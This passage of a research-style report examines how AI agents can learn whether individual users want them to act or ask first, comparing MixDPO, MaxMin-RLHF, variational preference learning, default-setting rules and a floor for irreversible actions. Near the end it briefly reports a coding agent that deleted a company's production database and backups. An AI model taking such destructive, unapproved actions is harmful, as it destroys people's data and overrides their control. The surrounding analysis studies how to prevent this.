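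L_DPO = −E[ln σ(β·Δr)]

E averages over all comparisons, and σ is the S-shaped logit formula. The strength β is a positive number that sets how much a gap in scores affects the choice probability, and it is the same for every comparison. At the usual value of 0.1, a gap of 10 means a 73 percent chance of choosing the higher-scoring response.

*MixDPO* makes β random, as in a mixed logit:

L_MixDPO = −E[ln E_β σ(β·Δr)]

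Suppose β is 0.02 half the time and 0.18 the other half. At a gap of 10, the two choice probabilities are 55 and 86 percent, and the loss uses their average, 70 percent.

The paper tries two distributions for β, and training adjusts their parameters along with the language model. In the log-normal version, β = e^(μ + sε), where ε comes from a standard bell curve, and the software averages over 16 draws. In the gamma version, which has a shape k and a rate λ, the average has an exact solution. For a positive gap it is

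1 − (λ/(λ + Δr))^k + (λ/(λ + 2Δr))^k − …

The log-normal version takes about 2 percent longer to train than DPO, and the gamma version about 10 percent longer.

The researchers trained two small models on about 55,000 comparisons from each of three datasets. PRISM's designers recruited its more than 1,500 annotators to capture differences in values. Community Alignment has 3,196 annotators from several cultures, though the experiment used only the English part. Anthropic HH, which covers helpfulness and harmlessness, comes from about 115 crowd workers. GPT-4-Turbo compared each trained model's answers with those of the same model before preference training. The table shows how often GPT-4-Turbo preferred the trained model.

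| Dataset and model | DPO | Log-normal | Gamma |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| PRISM, Pythia-2.8B | 51.1% | 59.6% | 62.3% |
| PRISM, Llama-3.2-1B | 65.0% | 67.6% | 67.9% |
| Community Alignment, Pythia-2.8B | 35.9% | 41.2% | 47.6% |
| Community Alignment, Llama-3.2-1B | 70.7% | 70.8% | 67.5% |
| Anthropic HH, Pythia-2.8B | 69.3% | 71.7% | 58.2% |
| Anthropic HH, Llama-3.2-1B | 71.6% | 73.8% | 54.9% |

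The paper's headline gain of 11.2 points, for the gamma version on PRISM with Pythia-2.8B, is questionable because the appendix gives a gain of only 5.3 points in what appears to be the same setting, from 58.67 percent for DPO to 64.00 percent for the gamma version. A log-normal version with parameters fixed throughout training reached 63.50 percent, so most of the gain may come from changing the shape of the loss rather than from learning how much preferences vary.

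The gamma results on Anthropic HH are also hard to reconcile with the paper's explanation. According to the paper, when people's preferences are similar, the distribution of β narrows and the method behaves like ordinary DPO. The variance fell on that dataset, but the gamma version was 11 and 17 points worse than DPO.

*MixDPO* also measures how well the trained model fits different subgroups. Its "preference margin" is the log-probability the model gives to the response a person preferred, minus that of the other response. On PRISM with Pythia-2.8B, both versions raised the average margin, whether comparisons or subgroups were weighted equally. The margin rose across age, gender, education and employment groups, and across conversations about values, controversies and topics of the user's choice. This is some evidence that the overall improvement didn't come from fitting small groups less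 well. But a wider margin on pairs the model already ranks correctly doesn't help people whose preferences it ranks incorrectly.

### Why random strength can't represent opposite preferences

Because β is always positive, the averaged probability is above one half whenever Δr is positive and below one half whenever Δr is negative. The model therefore assigns everyone the same ranking of responses. In the 60/40 example, 42.4 percent of answers are "act". With β at 0.1, the model would fit this by scoring acting 3.1 below asking. Any other distribution of positive strengths would change the size of the gap, but would still imply that everyone leans towards asking. The 40 percent who want the agent to act would appear only as people who made a mistake. The paper acknowledges that it models how strongly people feel and not which way they lean.

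Allowing negative values of β wouldn't solve this, because a negative β reverses all of a person's preferences. A user who wanted the agent to send emails without asking would also want them to be badly written. Representing users who disagree about asking but agree about good writing requires separate scores for each group, or at least separate coefficients for the two features.

The method also averages over β separately for each comparison, so it treats five answers from one user as if they came from five different users. If the 60/40 users answered the same question twice, the method would predict matching answers 51 percent of the time instead of the true 79 percent. For the same reason, a large variance in β doesn't show that people differ in how strongly they feel. It could also arise because some comparisons are easier than others.

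Linking a user's choices isn't enough by itself, either. *Users as Annotators* (2025) uses the EM algorithm to combine each user's choices over time, but it infers how attentive the user is. Attentiveness is a scale difference, so inferring it wouldn't reveal that two attentive users want opposite things.

### A reward model for each group

*MaxMin-RLHF* (Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues, 2024) gave each group its own reward model. Its version of the EM algorithm assigns each user to the reward model that makes all of that user's choices most probable, refits each model on its own users and repeats. Each user counts entirely towards one group, unlike in a standard latent class logit. The method needs several comparisons from each person, linked by an identifier, and the developer has to choose the number of groups in advance.

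The second stage trains one language model to maximise the average reward of the worst-off group, with a penalty for moving too far from its original behaviour.

To test this, Chakraborty and colleagues had GPT-4 play users with written preferences. They mixed 60 users from two groups, and after four rounds the algorithm had sorted them all correctly. They also tested a single reward model, which predicted the first group's choices with 66.8 percent accuracy and the second's with 70.4 percent when the groups were equally large. When the first group was ten times as large, accuracy was 71.6 percent for that group and 42.0 percent for the minority. Because 42.0 percent is worse than guessing, training on this reward would tend to push the model towards answers the minority disliked.

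A language model trained on the lopsided reward beat its starting version 55 percent of the time by the majority's standards and 45 percent by the minority's. The max-min model scored 57.5 and 60 percent. Each figure comes from only 50 prompts and could easily be off by 7 points. However, the minority also did better under max-min in two other pairs of groups.

An earlier test with GPT-2 shows why these results may not carry over to agents. The majority wanted positive film reviews and the minority wanted short ones. A short positive review satisfies both groups, but an agent can't both send an email immediately and wait for approval.

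When no answer pleases everyone, the max-min result can depend on an arbitrary choice of zero point. Suppose an agent acts with probability p in the 60/40 population. If both reward models score asking at 0, the average rewards are −2p for the asking class and 2p for the acting class, so the worse-off class does best if the agent always asks. If both models score acting at 0 instead, the rewards are 2(1 − p) and −2(1 − p), and the worse-off class does best if the agent always acts. Comparisons determine only the differences between scores, so they fit both versions equally well. The max-min objective is therefore not well defined until the developer decides when the two classes count as equally well off.

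According to *MPO* (2025), this kind of training is also unstable because it has to balance competing objectives, and resource-intensive because it needs several reward models and reinforcement learning.

Other methods, such as EM-DPO, train a separate policy for each group. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) compares this to moving from a single-winner election to a multi-winner one. Training separate policies avoids the max-min problem, but the developer then has to work out which policy each user should get.

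Training one policy directly on comparisons, without a reward model, is difficult. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2025) shows that this approach can find the policy with the best average reward if someone from every user type labels every pair, but the loss uses only the pairs on which all types agree. If one user from each class in the 60/40 example labelled every pair about acting, they would agree only 21 percent of the time, and only when one of them chose against their usual preference. The paper's more efficient alternative is to learn a reward model for each type, average the rewards, and relabel the data using the average.

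### Inferring a user's preferences from a few answers

*Personalizing Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Variational Preference Learning* (Poddar, Wan and colleagues, 2024) introduced variational preference learning, which summarises what each user wants as a list of numbers, z, rather than sorting users into a fixed number of groups. A network called an encoder converts a user's answers into a probability distribution over z. The reward model takes z as an extra input, so it can score the same response highly for one user and poorly for another.

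Training maximises

E[ln P(user's choices | z)] − w·KL(q(z | user's answers) ‖ N(0, I))

The first term rewards accurate predictions. In the second, q is the encoder's distribution for the user, N(0, I) is a standard bell curve in every dimension, and KL measures how far q is from N(0, I). This penalty, with weight w, discourages the encoder from memorising each user. z works much like a person's coefficients in a mixed logit, except that the reward model can use it in any way that helps prediction.

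Comparisons don't fix the scale of a reward, so some values of z can produce much larger rewards than others. In simulated robot tasks, Poddar and colleagues dealt with this by replacing each reward with the chance that the user would prefer that outcome to the alternatives, which is in effect a Borda count for each user. They also had the system choose the most informative questions, and it needed half as many to perform as well as it did with random questions.

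For language models, the researchers built user types from GPT-4's ratings of chatbot answers. For example, one type always preferred the more helpful answer and another the more honest one. The encoder received two to eight choices from each user. With two types, the reward model based on GPT-2 predicted 74.8 percent of choices correctly, compared with 49.8 percent for a pooled model. The pooled model could hardly have done better, because the researchers had kept only pairs on which the types disagreed.

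Kim and Kim (2026), in *Swap-guided Preference Learning for Personalized Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, found that the method can fail without any obvious sign. The encoder gives every user the same z, and the reward model learns to ignore it, so it becomes a pooled model again. On data with four user types, this happened with both language models at every penalty weight they tried.

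Their fix pairs each user with an imaginary one who makes the opposite choice every time. They train the encoder so that swapping one for the other flips the sign of z's average but leaves z's spread unchanged. They also let z have a more flexible distribution than a bell curve and let the reward model vary how much it relies on z.

| Test | Pooled model | Variational preference learning | With swapped users |
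| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Poddar and colleagues, GPT-2, two types | 49.8% | 74.8% | – |
| Poddar and colleagues, GPT-2, four types | 53.5% | 61.5% | – |
| Kim and Kim, Llama-3.1-8B, two types | 62.6% | 62.7% | 63.7% |
| Kim and Kim, Llama-3.1-8B, four types | 57.4% | 57.1% | 62.2% |

Kim and Kim's pooled model did much better on two types than Poddar and colleagues' did, probably because Kim and Kim's test kept more pairs on which the types agree, so the gains in the two papers aren't comparable. But the lower half of the table shows the risk of training a "personalised" reward model without checking it against a pooled one. A simple check is to reverse all of a user's answers and see whether the predictions change.

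### Training agents to ask the right amount

In *Training Proactive and Personalized LLM Agents*, Sun, Zhou and colleagues (2025) trained an agent with simulated users who had preferences about questions. They made coding and research tasks vague so the agent lacked information, and gave it a tool for asking the user. The language model GPT-5 Nano played the user and could see the full task.

The researchers wrote 20 preferences, trained the agent on 12 of them, and kept eight for testing. Several concern how much or when the agent should ask. One user dislikes any questions, another wants at least three, a third answers only at the start, and a fourth wants the agent to try first and ask only when it gets stuck. Most of the others concern the form of the question, such as multiple choice.

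The reward for each attempt has three parts:

- a score for completing the task;
- a bonus of 0.05 if all questions are easy for the user to answer, with a penalty of 0.1 for each question the user can't answer and 0.5 for each that would take the user real work;
- a bonus of 0.05 for following the user's preference, with a penalty for breaking it.

Under the last penalty, the agent loses 1 point if it asks any questions when the user dislikes them, and 3 points if it asks none when the user wants three. Training then limits the total to between 0 and 1. For the user who dislikes questions, an attempt that earns 0.7 for the task after one easy question therefore gets a total of 0, while an attempt that earns 0.4 without asking anything gets about 0.45. This gives the agent a strong incentive to treat these users differently.

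The table shows the results on the coding task, which was to find the functions that needed changing.

| Score (0 to 100) | Before training | Full reward | Without the preference reward | Task reward only |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Task success | 38.6 | 56.3 | 55.5 | 56.8 |
| Low effort for the user | 43.7 | 75.6 | 87.2 | 42.5 |
| Following preferences | 69.1 | 89.3 | 47.3 | 57.4 |

Training on task success alone made the agent worse at following preferences. The full reward reversed this with almost no loss of task success, so an agent can learn to follow such preferences if the reward includes them. GPT-5, without this training, scored only 13.0 for following preferences.

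It is less clear whether this agent learned whom not to ask. Sun and colleagues calculated the preference score only from sessions in which the agent asked at least one question. For a user who wants no questions, the score therefore counts only failures, so it can't show whether the agent learned to leave that user alone. The eight preferences used to test generalisation don't show this either, because they all concern the form of the questions, such as asking in Italian, without commas or with a joke.

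The researchers' choice of penalties also greatly affected how much the agent asked. In preliminary experiments, it asked an average of 4.65 questions without bonuses or penalties, 0.81 with penalties alone, and 1.10 with both. None of these numbers came from data on how much real users mind being asked.

Sun and colleagues tested the agent on people. Thirty-three participants with programming experience completed 300 sessions with one of three agents. They gave the trained agent an average overall score of 3.75, compared with 3.45 for the same model before training and 3.79 for GPT-5. The trained agent asked questions in 98 percent of its sessions, and participants considered the number of questions about right in 79 percent. Some still complained that the questions were too many or too generic.

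This suggests that asking is a good default for vague coding tasks, but it is weak evidence that the agent adapts to different users, because it asked in 98 percent of sessions and so treated nearly everyone alike. Participants could also see the full bug description and the correct fix, which made the agent's questions easier to answer than they would be for someone who had only noticed that the software was broken.

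### Inferring preferences from past conversations

*PrefIx* tests whether existing agents can adapt without further training. Its simulated users each have one of 31 preference settings. A user may want to confirm every action, no actions, or a group of related actions once. Other settings cover whether the agent should take the initiative or wait for a go-ahead, and whether it should ask before retrying after an error. The users show their preferences only indirectly, for instance by becoming impatient when the agent asks for confirmation.

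The researchers ran four models with and without a sample of earlier conversation from which to infer the preference. The same four models rated how well each agent's behaviour matched the preference, on a scale from 1 to 5. With the sample, the average rating rose from 3.28 to 3.88, or 18.5 percent. Gemini 3 Flash improved by 32 percent, but Kimi K2 by only 4 percent. Gains were smaller for settings about strategy and initiative than for those about transparency, which suggests that agents can more easily explain what they are doing than change how much they do unprompted.

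Some of the improvement may come from the agents' instructions rather than the user's history. The agents that received the history were also instructed differently. They were told to infer preferences and warned that both missing and unnecessary confirmations would count against them. Giving some agents the same instructions with another user's history would separate the two effects. The ratings are reasonably credible because they had a correlation of 0.75 with five volunteers' ratings, but the volunteers rated only 20 conversations. With about nine test cases per setting, the study also provides little evidence about any one preference.

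### From simulated users to real ones

If researchers simulate two types of user and an algorithm finds both, that shows the algorithm works on that kind of data. It doesn't show whether real users fall into those two types, how many belong to each, or whether anyone holds those preferences. A harder test would include simulated users whose preferences vary smoothly, to see whether the algorithm reports groups that don't exist.

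Simulated users are also much simpler than people. Each has one preference that applies to every task, whereas in the car survey 60 percent of the variation remained after accounting for general differences between drivers and between functions. In the shopping study, a person's choices about clothes did little to predict their choices about hotels. An encoder that reads eight answers about emails might therefore learn little about how the same user wants an agent to handle purchases. Simulated users also don't suffer the consequences of an agent's mistakes, such as losing a client over a badly judged email, or start approving requests without reading them after many prompts.

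Preferences about whether an agent should act or ask also depend on how reliable people think the agent is. People can read two chatbot answers and judge them on the spot, but to choose between "send" and "ask first" they have to guess whether the email contains a mistake. A reward model trained on such choices could be out of date as soon as the agent improves, even if nobody's attitude to mistakes has changed.

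Act-or-ask data may be easier to work with in one respect. Kim and Kim suggest that the encoder fails partly because it has to compress complicated differences between texts. If both versions of an email have the same wording and differ only in whether the agent asks, the encoder has much less to compress, and the swapped user becomes a realistic person who wants the opposite amount of asking. On a simple dataset about favourite pets, where every comparison used the same prompt, their method predicted every choice correctly. The original method predicted 99.7 percent correctly with the smaller language model but only 75.3 percent with the larger one, so results would still need checking even with simple data.

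## Choosing a default when users differ

A developer with good panel data may know that users differ without knowing whether they form two groups or a smooth range, but must still choose a default. The best choice depends less on the number of groups than on why users differ and how bad each kind of mistake is.

### Matching the remedy to the differences

If users agree about each task but want different things on different tasks, the developer can set a default for each task type without knowing anything about the user. *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents* (Wu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) found large differences between task types. Its 205 participants, all in the United States, trained an imaginary personal assistant by deciding whether it could share pieces of their data with other software. For each piece, they chose between "yes, always", "yes, but ask me next time",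 "no, but ask me next time" and "no, never". They chose "yes, always" for 55.6 percent of requests about entertainment but 22.2 percent of those about finance.

The topic of a task is a rough guide, though. Within travel, participants chose "always" for 43.9 percent of requests involving the calendar and 17.8 percent of those involving cloud storage, where the assistant was fetching documents such as passport scans. Grouping tasks by what could go wrong would probably work better than grouping them by topic.

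If some people want more asking than others on every task, the developer can offer a few presets (named bundles of settings) or ask new users a question when they start. The question should describe a case like the email to Maria, because two people who call themselves cautious may mean different things. A single personal setting would suit many participants in this study, since 46.3 percent of them allowed about the same share of requests in each area of life (a standard deviation below 0.1). For about 27 percent, the share varied a lot (0.2 or more), so one setting would often be wrong for them.

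When the difference between two users depends on the task, the agent has to learn from each user's early choices. Most of the variation in the car survey was an unknown mixture of noise and preferences about specific functions. A sensible product for those drivers would start with a default for each function, add one personal setting, and make exceptions only after a driver had made the same choice several times. If the differences between users are nearly all noise, even the personal setting is a mistake, because it would treat people differently based on random errors in their choices.

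### Three rules for a single default

Some users will skip the opening question, so the developer still needs one default for them. Suppose the agent finishes drafting the reply to Maria at 11 p.m., when the user may be asleep, and Maria's Friday may be full by morning. The agent can wait for approval, send the reply at once, or wait an hour and send it if the user hasn't answered. The losses below are invented, and measure how much worse each behaviour is for a user than the one that user likes best. A user is satisfied if the loss is below 1.

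| Default | Loss to asking users (60%) | Loss to acting users (40%) | Average loss | Worst group's loss | Users satisfied |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Wait for approval | 0 | 5 | 2.0 | 5 | 60% |
| Wait an hour, then send | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 0% |
| Send at once | 2 | 0 | 1.2 | 2 | 40% |

A developer who wants the highest average utility should have the agent send at once. One who wants the smallest loss for the worst-off group should have it wait an hour, and one who wants to satisfy the most people should have it wait for approval. As with the squared and threshold losses earlier, the best default changes with the standard even though the population stays the same.

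Maximising average utility uses the most information, since it accounts for both how many people a default hurts and how badly. But it requires comparing one person's annoyance with another's, and anonymous comparisons aren't always enough to determine which option has the higher average.

Minimising the loss of the worst-off class doesn't require knowing the class sizes, which is useful when they are poorly estimated. But a class with 1 percent of users then counts as much as one with 60 percent, and an analyst can create such a small class by adding one more class to the model. Measuring each user's loss relative to their favourite option settles the zero-point problem that max-min training ran into, but the developer chooses that zero point and can't infer it from the data.

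The share of satisfied users is the easiest of the three to measure, because researchers can ask users in a survey whether a behaviour would be acceptable. But it counts a mild nuisance and a lost client equally if users find both unacceptable.

For everyday tasks, a reasonable compromise is to choose the default with the lowest average loss among those that keep every sizeable group's loss under some limit. In this example, the agent would send at once if the limit were 2, but wait an hour if it were 1.8. The limit is a judgement about fairness that no choice model can supply.

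### Learning from a user's first choices

An agent that learns can use a different default for each user. Suppose that, during the day, sending an email unasked costs an asking user 5 and a needless question costs an acting user 1. If q is the probability that the user belongs to the asking class, acting has an expected cost of 5q and asking has an expected cost of 1 − q. The agent should therefore ask while

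5q > 1 − q, which means q > 1/6

For a new user in the 60/40 population, q is 0.60, so the agent asks. The prompt should offer both "send" and "send, and stop asking about emails like this", because a user who approves an email may still have wanted to see it first. If the user picks the second option, q falls to 0.169 by Bayes' theorem. This is still just above the threshold of 1/6, so the agent asks about the next email too. If the user picks that option again, q falls to 0.027 and the agent starts sending emails without asking.

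In general, the agent stops asking when a user has made two more "act" choices than "ask" choices. Users who prefer action reach that point after 2.6 questions on average. About 1.8 percent of users who prefer to be asked also reach it, by giving uncharacteristic answers. Over 50 emails, the average penalty per user is about 3.7, compared with 20 if the agent always asks and 150 if it never asks.

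This rule is flawed because it considers only the next email. Once the agent stops asking, it also stops learning, so it never corrects its misjudgments of asking users. With 48 emails left, an agent that planned ahead would ask a third time, because the question would add an average loss of about 1.1 per user, mostly by bothering acting users, but avoid a loss of about 4.9 by catching some of the misjudged asking users.

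With other losses, the threshold is the loss from a needless question divided by the sum of the two losses. The table assumes the same two classes for every task.

| Task | Cost of acting unasked | Cost of a needless question | Ask while q is above | "Act" choices before the agent acts |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Moving a calendar entry | 1 | 1 | 0.500 | 1 |
| Email to Maria | 5 | 1 | 0.167 | 2 |
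| Email to an important client | 50 | 1 | 0.020 | 3 |
| Deleting a folder for good | 1,000 | 1 | 0.001 | 4 |
| Urgent email while the user is busy | 5 | 10 | 0.667 | 0 |

If the penalty for the email to Maria were 4.9 instead of 5, one "act" choice would be enough. Nobody can measure such penalties that precisely, so a developer should look for a policy that does fairly well across a range of values.

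Thresholds of this kind go back to Horvitz (1999), in *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces*. The paper describes LookOut, a Microsoft Research program that read an email the user had opened and estimated the probability p that the user wanted to schedule something. If A means acting, G means that the user has the goal, and ¬ means "not", the break-even probability p* is the value of p that solves

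p·u(A,G) + (1 − p)·u(A,¬G) = p·u(¬A,G) + (1 − p)·u(¬A,¬G)

The left side is the expected utility of acting, and the right side is the expected utility of doing nothing. Horvitz then adds asking as an option, which gives one threshold between doing nothing and asking and a higher one between asking and acting. The 1/6 rule states the higher threshold as the probability that the user does not want the agent to act, so the agent should act when the probability that the user does want it to is above 5/6.

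LookOut's thresholds could change with the situation. The threshold for acting rises when the user is concentrating on something else, because an unwanted action then does more harm, and falls when the user is rushed, because doing nothing then does more harm. Users could enter their own utilities or just set the two thresholds directly. But LookOut's p concerned what the user wanted from one message, and q concerns what kind of user this is. An agent needs to estimate both, since even a user who strongly prefers that the agent act on its own doesn't want a reply sent to the wrong person.

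### When forcing a choice beats a default

The developer could also set no default and make every new user choose. The best evidence on this comes from American workplace retirement plans. In *Optimal Defaults and Active Decisions*, Carroll, Choi and colleagues (2009) studied a company that, until November 1997, required new employees to return a form within 30 days saying whether they wanted to join the plan. The company then switched to a phone line that employees could call to enrol.

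Requiring employees to choose raised initial enrolment by 28 percentage points. Three months after joining the company, these employees had a saving pattern that took 30 months to emerge under the phone system. The company changed other features of the plan at the same time, but Carroll and colleagues argue that these changes made joining more attractive under the phone system, so the true effect may have been larger.

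Their model explains why people don't immediately change a default they dislike. Until they switch, they lose an amount each period proportional to the square of the gap between their savings rate and their ideal rate. Switching takes effort, and the amount varies from period to period, so it can be worth waiting for a convenient moment. People also procrastinate because they give extra weight to effort they have to make now.

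A slightly bad default can do more harm than a worse one, because users may keep putting off changing it. In a simplified example, changing a setting always takes 5 units of effort, and the user gives future effort and trouble three quarters of their real weight. If the default causes this user 1 unit of trouble a day, changing it today feels like 5, while changing it tomorrow feels like 0.75 × (5 + 1) = 4.5. The user puts it off, and does the same each day after that. After ten days, the delay has caused 10 units of trouble, twice the effort of switching. If the default caused 2 units a day, waiting would feel like 0.75 × (5 + 2) = 5.25, so the user would change it at once.

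In the full model, the best policy depends on how much people procrastinate and how widely their ideals are spread:

- If they procrastinate badly, forcing a choice is always best.
- At intermediate levels, forcing a choice is best if ideals vary widely, and a default in the middle is best if they don't.
- If they procrastinate only a little, a middle default is still best for similar people. For people with widely varying ideals, the best default is off to one side, so that those far from it switch quickly and those near it can take their time.

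In *Passive Decisions and Potent Defaults*, Choi, Laibson and colleagues also found that an extreme default is sometimes better than one near the average. Both results go against the intuition, which Carroll and colleagues attribute to Sunstein and Thaler, that a good default is one few people opt out of.

This partly applies to agents. Users differ, and if many Claude Code users took months to discover auto-approval, a forced choice on the first day would have saved them a lot of clicking. But an employee can reasonably choose a savings rate in advance, whereas the right amount of asking depends on tasks a new user hasn't yet given the agent. Carroll and colleagues warn that defaults are better than forced choices when people know less than the planner about their own best option, as with financial illiteracy. Beginners with agents are probably in that position, since experience changed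 people's answers in the route-choice experiment.

The off-centre default is riskier for agents than for pensions. An agent that asked about everything would certainly push users who want it to act on its own to change the setting, but some would leave, and others would overreact by switching off every check. An agent that never asked would be worse, because a user who wants to be asked might not notice the problem until the agent had sent a bad email.

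Unlike pension plans, agents can postpone the forced choice until the user has a real case to decide. The developer can require a decision about emails when the agent has its first email ready, with the text on the screen. This keeps most of the benefit of an active decision and avoids a questionnaire about hypothetical tasks.

### Predicting what a user would permit

Wu and colleagues tested how well software could make such decisions for people. They gave o3-mini, an OpenAI language model, the user's earlier decisions, age range, education, gender, experience with AI and attitude to privacy. Their predictor also used collaborative filtering, the method behind many film recommendations, which predicts a person's choices from those of people who chose similarly before. To test it, they hid a fifth of the questions at a time and predicted the answers from the rest.

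| Questions in the user's history | Correct predictions | "Never share" decisions predicted as "share" | "Always share" decisions predicted as "don't share" |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 66.9% | 30.6% | 34.3% |
| 1 to 4 | 77.7% | 25.4% | 20.9% |
| 4 to 16 | 85.1% | 15.2% | 14.8% |

A few past choices clearly improve the predictions. Participants had allowed 69.3 percent of these requests, so always predicting "share" would have been right more often than the predictions made without any history, but it would also have shared everything that people wanted to keep private.

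A more serious limitation is that the test covered only "always" and "never" decisions. On average, participants gave one of those answers to 44.5 percent of the requests for necessary data, and for the other 55.5 percent they wanted the assistant to ask again next time. The predictor can therefore estimate whether someone with a firm view would share a piece of data, but not whether that person wants to be asked, which is what someone choosing a default needs to know.

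The predictor's accuracy also varied by user and by request. It was perfect for 12.7 percent of users but averaged 69.7 percent accuracy for the worst fifth. For one user, who shared freely in some areas of life and refused in others, it was right 49 percent of the time. Accuracy ranged from 80.1 percent for smart-home requests to 87.4 percent for work requests. Among types of data, accuracy was 100 percent for fitness goals but only 59.1 percent for payment details. People disagreed most about sensitive data, so the predictor was least accurate where mistakes mattered most. Most of its mistakes there were overly cautious, and it wrongly predicted refusal for 87.5 percent of the payment details that users were willing to share.

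An agent can use an imperfect predictor by automating only the confident predictions. Above a confidence score of 0.91, accuracy rose to 94.4 percent, but only 25.9 percent of requests qualified, and the user would have to decide the rest. Comparing the expected losses from sharing and asking is a better way to judge whether the agent needs to ask. Users had refused 7.2 percent of all the requests for which the prediction was "share". If wrongly sharing has a loss of 5, as it might for a hobby, and a needless question has a loss of 1, the expected loss is 0.36 for sharing and 0.93 for asking, so the agent should share. If wrongly sharing has a loss of 50, as it might for passport details, the expected loss of sharing rises to 3.6, and the agent should ask despite the prediction.

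### Objections to treating users differently

A segmented default harms the people it misclassifies, who may be worse off than under a pooled default. In the email example, they are the 1.8 percent of users who prefer to be asked but whose early answers were misleading. A pooled default that acts would impose the same harm on everyone who prefers to be asked, while one that asks would indefinitely bother everyone who prefers the agent to act. A developer can reduce the harm from misclassification by showing users what the agent has inferred, letting them change it in one click and having the agent check again from time to time. People whose wishes vary by task, such as the user with 49 percent accuracy, are harder to help, and the agent should use task defaults for them.

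Behaviour is a better basis for choosing a default than age or gender, although age and gender can be used before people have made any choices. In Wu and colleagues' study, older participants chose "always" less often, while men and women hardly differed. Suppose 70 percent of older users and 50 percent of younger ones belong to the asking class. After one "act" choice about an email, q would be 0.24 for an older user and 0.12 for a younger one, so the agent would ask the older user again and start acting for the younger one. It would treat them differently even though they had behaved identically, and sorting by age would save only about one opening question per person, which takes little effort to ask. Carroll and colleagues mention that employers seldom tailor savings defaults to individuals, partly because of legal worries about unequal treatment.

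Defaults also shape the data that developers use to choose the next default. If half of users keep whatever they are given, as in the earlier example, either default would look popular once it was in place, and a reward model or class model fitted to those settings would also overstate its popularity. Developers can correct for this by recording which default each user started with, treating an unchanged setting as missing information instead of evidence of a preference, and giving a small random share of new users a different default.

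The hardest objection is that none of these preferences belong to Maria. Users may be happy for an agent to act because any harm from its mistakes would fall on other people. Let h be the expected harm to others that a question would prevent. The expected loss from acting is then 5q + h, and the agent should ask while q is above (1 − h)/6. Raising h from 0 to 0.5 lowers this threshold from 0.167 to 0.083. At h = 1 or more, the agent should ask even if it is certain that the user would rather it didn't.

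However, h should include only harm that a question would prevent. Most of Anthropic's paid testers approved even a clearly dangerous command, so asking may prevent very little. Blocking the action, or delaying it so that someone can cancel, may protect other people better. Users can also misjudge their own interests. In the bargaining games, the delegate raised the group's gains, but most people preferred other kinds of help. In Wu and colleagues' study, participants agreed to share unnecessary data 78.2 percent of the time when they believed the task required it, so an agent that perfectly predicted their choices would share too much.

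### A common floor for irreversible actions

Under the table of thresholds, an agent could permanently delete a folder without asking after four "act" choices. The arithmetic is right, but it relies on a probability of only 0.0005 that the user is in the asking class. No model of user classes is that reliable, because the chance that the classes are wrong, or that someone else was at the keyboard, is much larger. The agent also can't use trial and error, because the deletion can't be undone.

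A common floor is a minimum level of protection that applies to everyone, whatever their preset or history. It should depend on how hard a mistake is to repair, so it need not cover every action that is technically irreversible. For example, it could leave out choosing a meeting time, since a second email can fix a bad choice, but it should cover deleting an archive that has no backup. If Anthropic's estimate of how many actions are irreversible is typical, such a floor would add at most about eight questions per thousand actions.

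OpenAI's 29 October 2026 version of the Model Spec has a layered structure that suits this idea. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), OpenAI sets firm boundaries, developers direct their applications within them, and users direct the model's work subject to both. OpenAI says in its announcement, *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, that models taking more consequential actions need good judgement in situations their instructions don't address.

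Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, compared the new text with the old and found that the principle "Control and communicate side effects" had moved from root level, which only OpenAI can change, to user level, where a user can explicitly override it. He regrets the change but notes that it may make little practical difference. Under a different root-level rule, models must now treat side effects as real unless told otherwise, even if the task looks like a simulation. Under the Spec, a model should also check with users who might not endorse a request on reflection, for example when they might regret an angry email.

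The Spec therefore doesn't require an agent to ask before every irreversible step. But user level is a good place for most of a floor's protections. According to Mowshowitz, only an explicit instruction can override a user-level principle, whereas context alone can override the weaker guidelines below it. A protection would then stay in place when an agent merely guessed that someone was an "acting" user, but that person could remove it by clearly telling the agent to empty a particular folder. The Spec also forbids getting around a restriction by delegating the task, and a floor would need the same rule because many agents can start other agents.

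A written rule does not guarantee that a model will follow it. KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026) points out that OpenAI concedes its deployed models "do not yet fully reflect the Model Spec". Lambert (2026), in *Ensuring proper AI security controls*, argues that the software around the model should enforce confirmations, because instructions in a prompt compete with everything else the model has learned and may drop out of its context. One of his examples is a coding agent that deleted a company's production database and its backups with a single call to a cloud provider in April 2026.

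Current products have parts of a floor. Claude Code's auto mode blocks the most dangerous actions whatever the user's approval history, but users can remove that protection in one step by switching to the mode that skips permission checks. OpenAI's custom GPTs offer permission options much like those in Wu and colleagues' study, but not "never". These options govern data sharing, and "always" can cover both harmless and sensitive requests unless the product separates them. The problem is greater for an agent with many tools. The agent described in OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) can browse websites, run code and reach files in services such as Google Drive, so a single permission mode would be far too coarse.

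A floor will annoy people who take consequential actions all day, such as sending contracts. They could approve a batch at once, with a limit on its size and recipients. Developers can also make an action less dangerous instead of having the agent ask about it. If holding each email for ten minutes reduced the harm of an unwanted one from 5 to 1, the threshold would rise from 1/6 to 1/2, and a single "act" choice would be enough.

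### A trial of segmented and pooled defaults

No published experiment appears to have compared segmented and pooled defaults for agents. The closest was the test of PlowPilot, the web agent that predicted when users would step in, but it did not include a pooled version.

A developer could run the experiment on routine replies to people the user already writes to. Every new user would answer two opening questions about such emails, each a choice between an agent that sends the reply and one that asks first. The developer would then randomly assign users to one of three arms. The last two columns give the expected cost per email in the 60/40 population, with costs of 5 and 1 as before. The "noisy answers" column assumes the same wishes and costs but less consistent answers, as if users' utilities were −0.5 and +0.5.

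| Arm | Default for these emails | Cost with consistent answers | Cost with noisy answers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pooled | Ask everyone | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| Segmented | Act for users who chose "act" twice; ask the rest | 0.13 | 0.67 |
| Shuffled | Act for an equally large share of users, picked at random | 1.23 | 1.03 |

The shuffled arm shows whether any benefit comes from matching users to the right default or from having the agent act more often. It gives some users a default they dislike, so it can be small, and the common floor should apply in all three arms.

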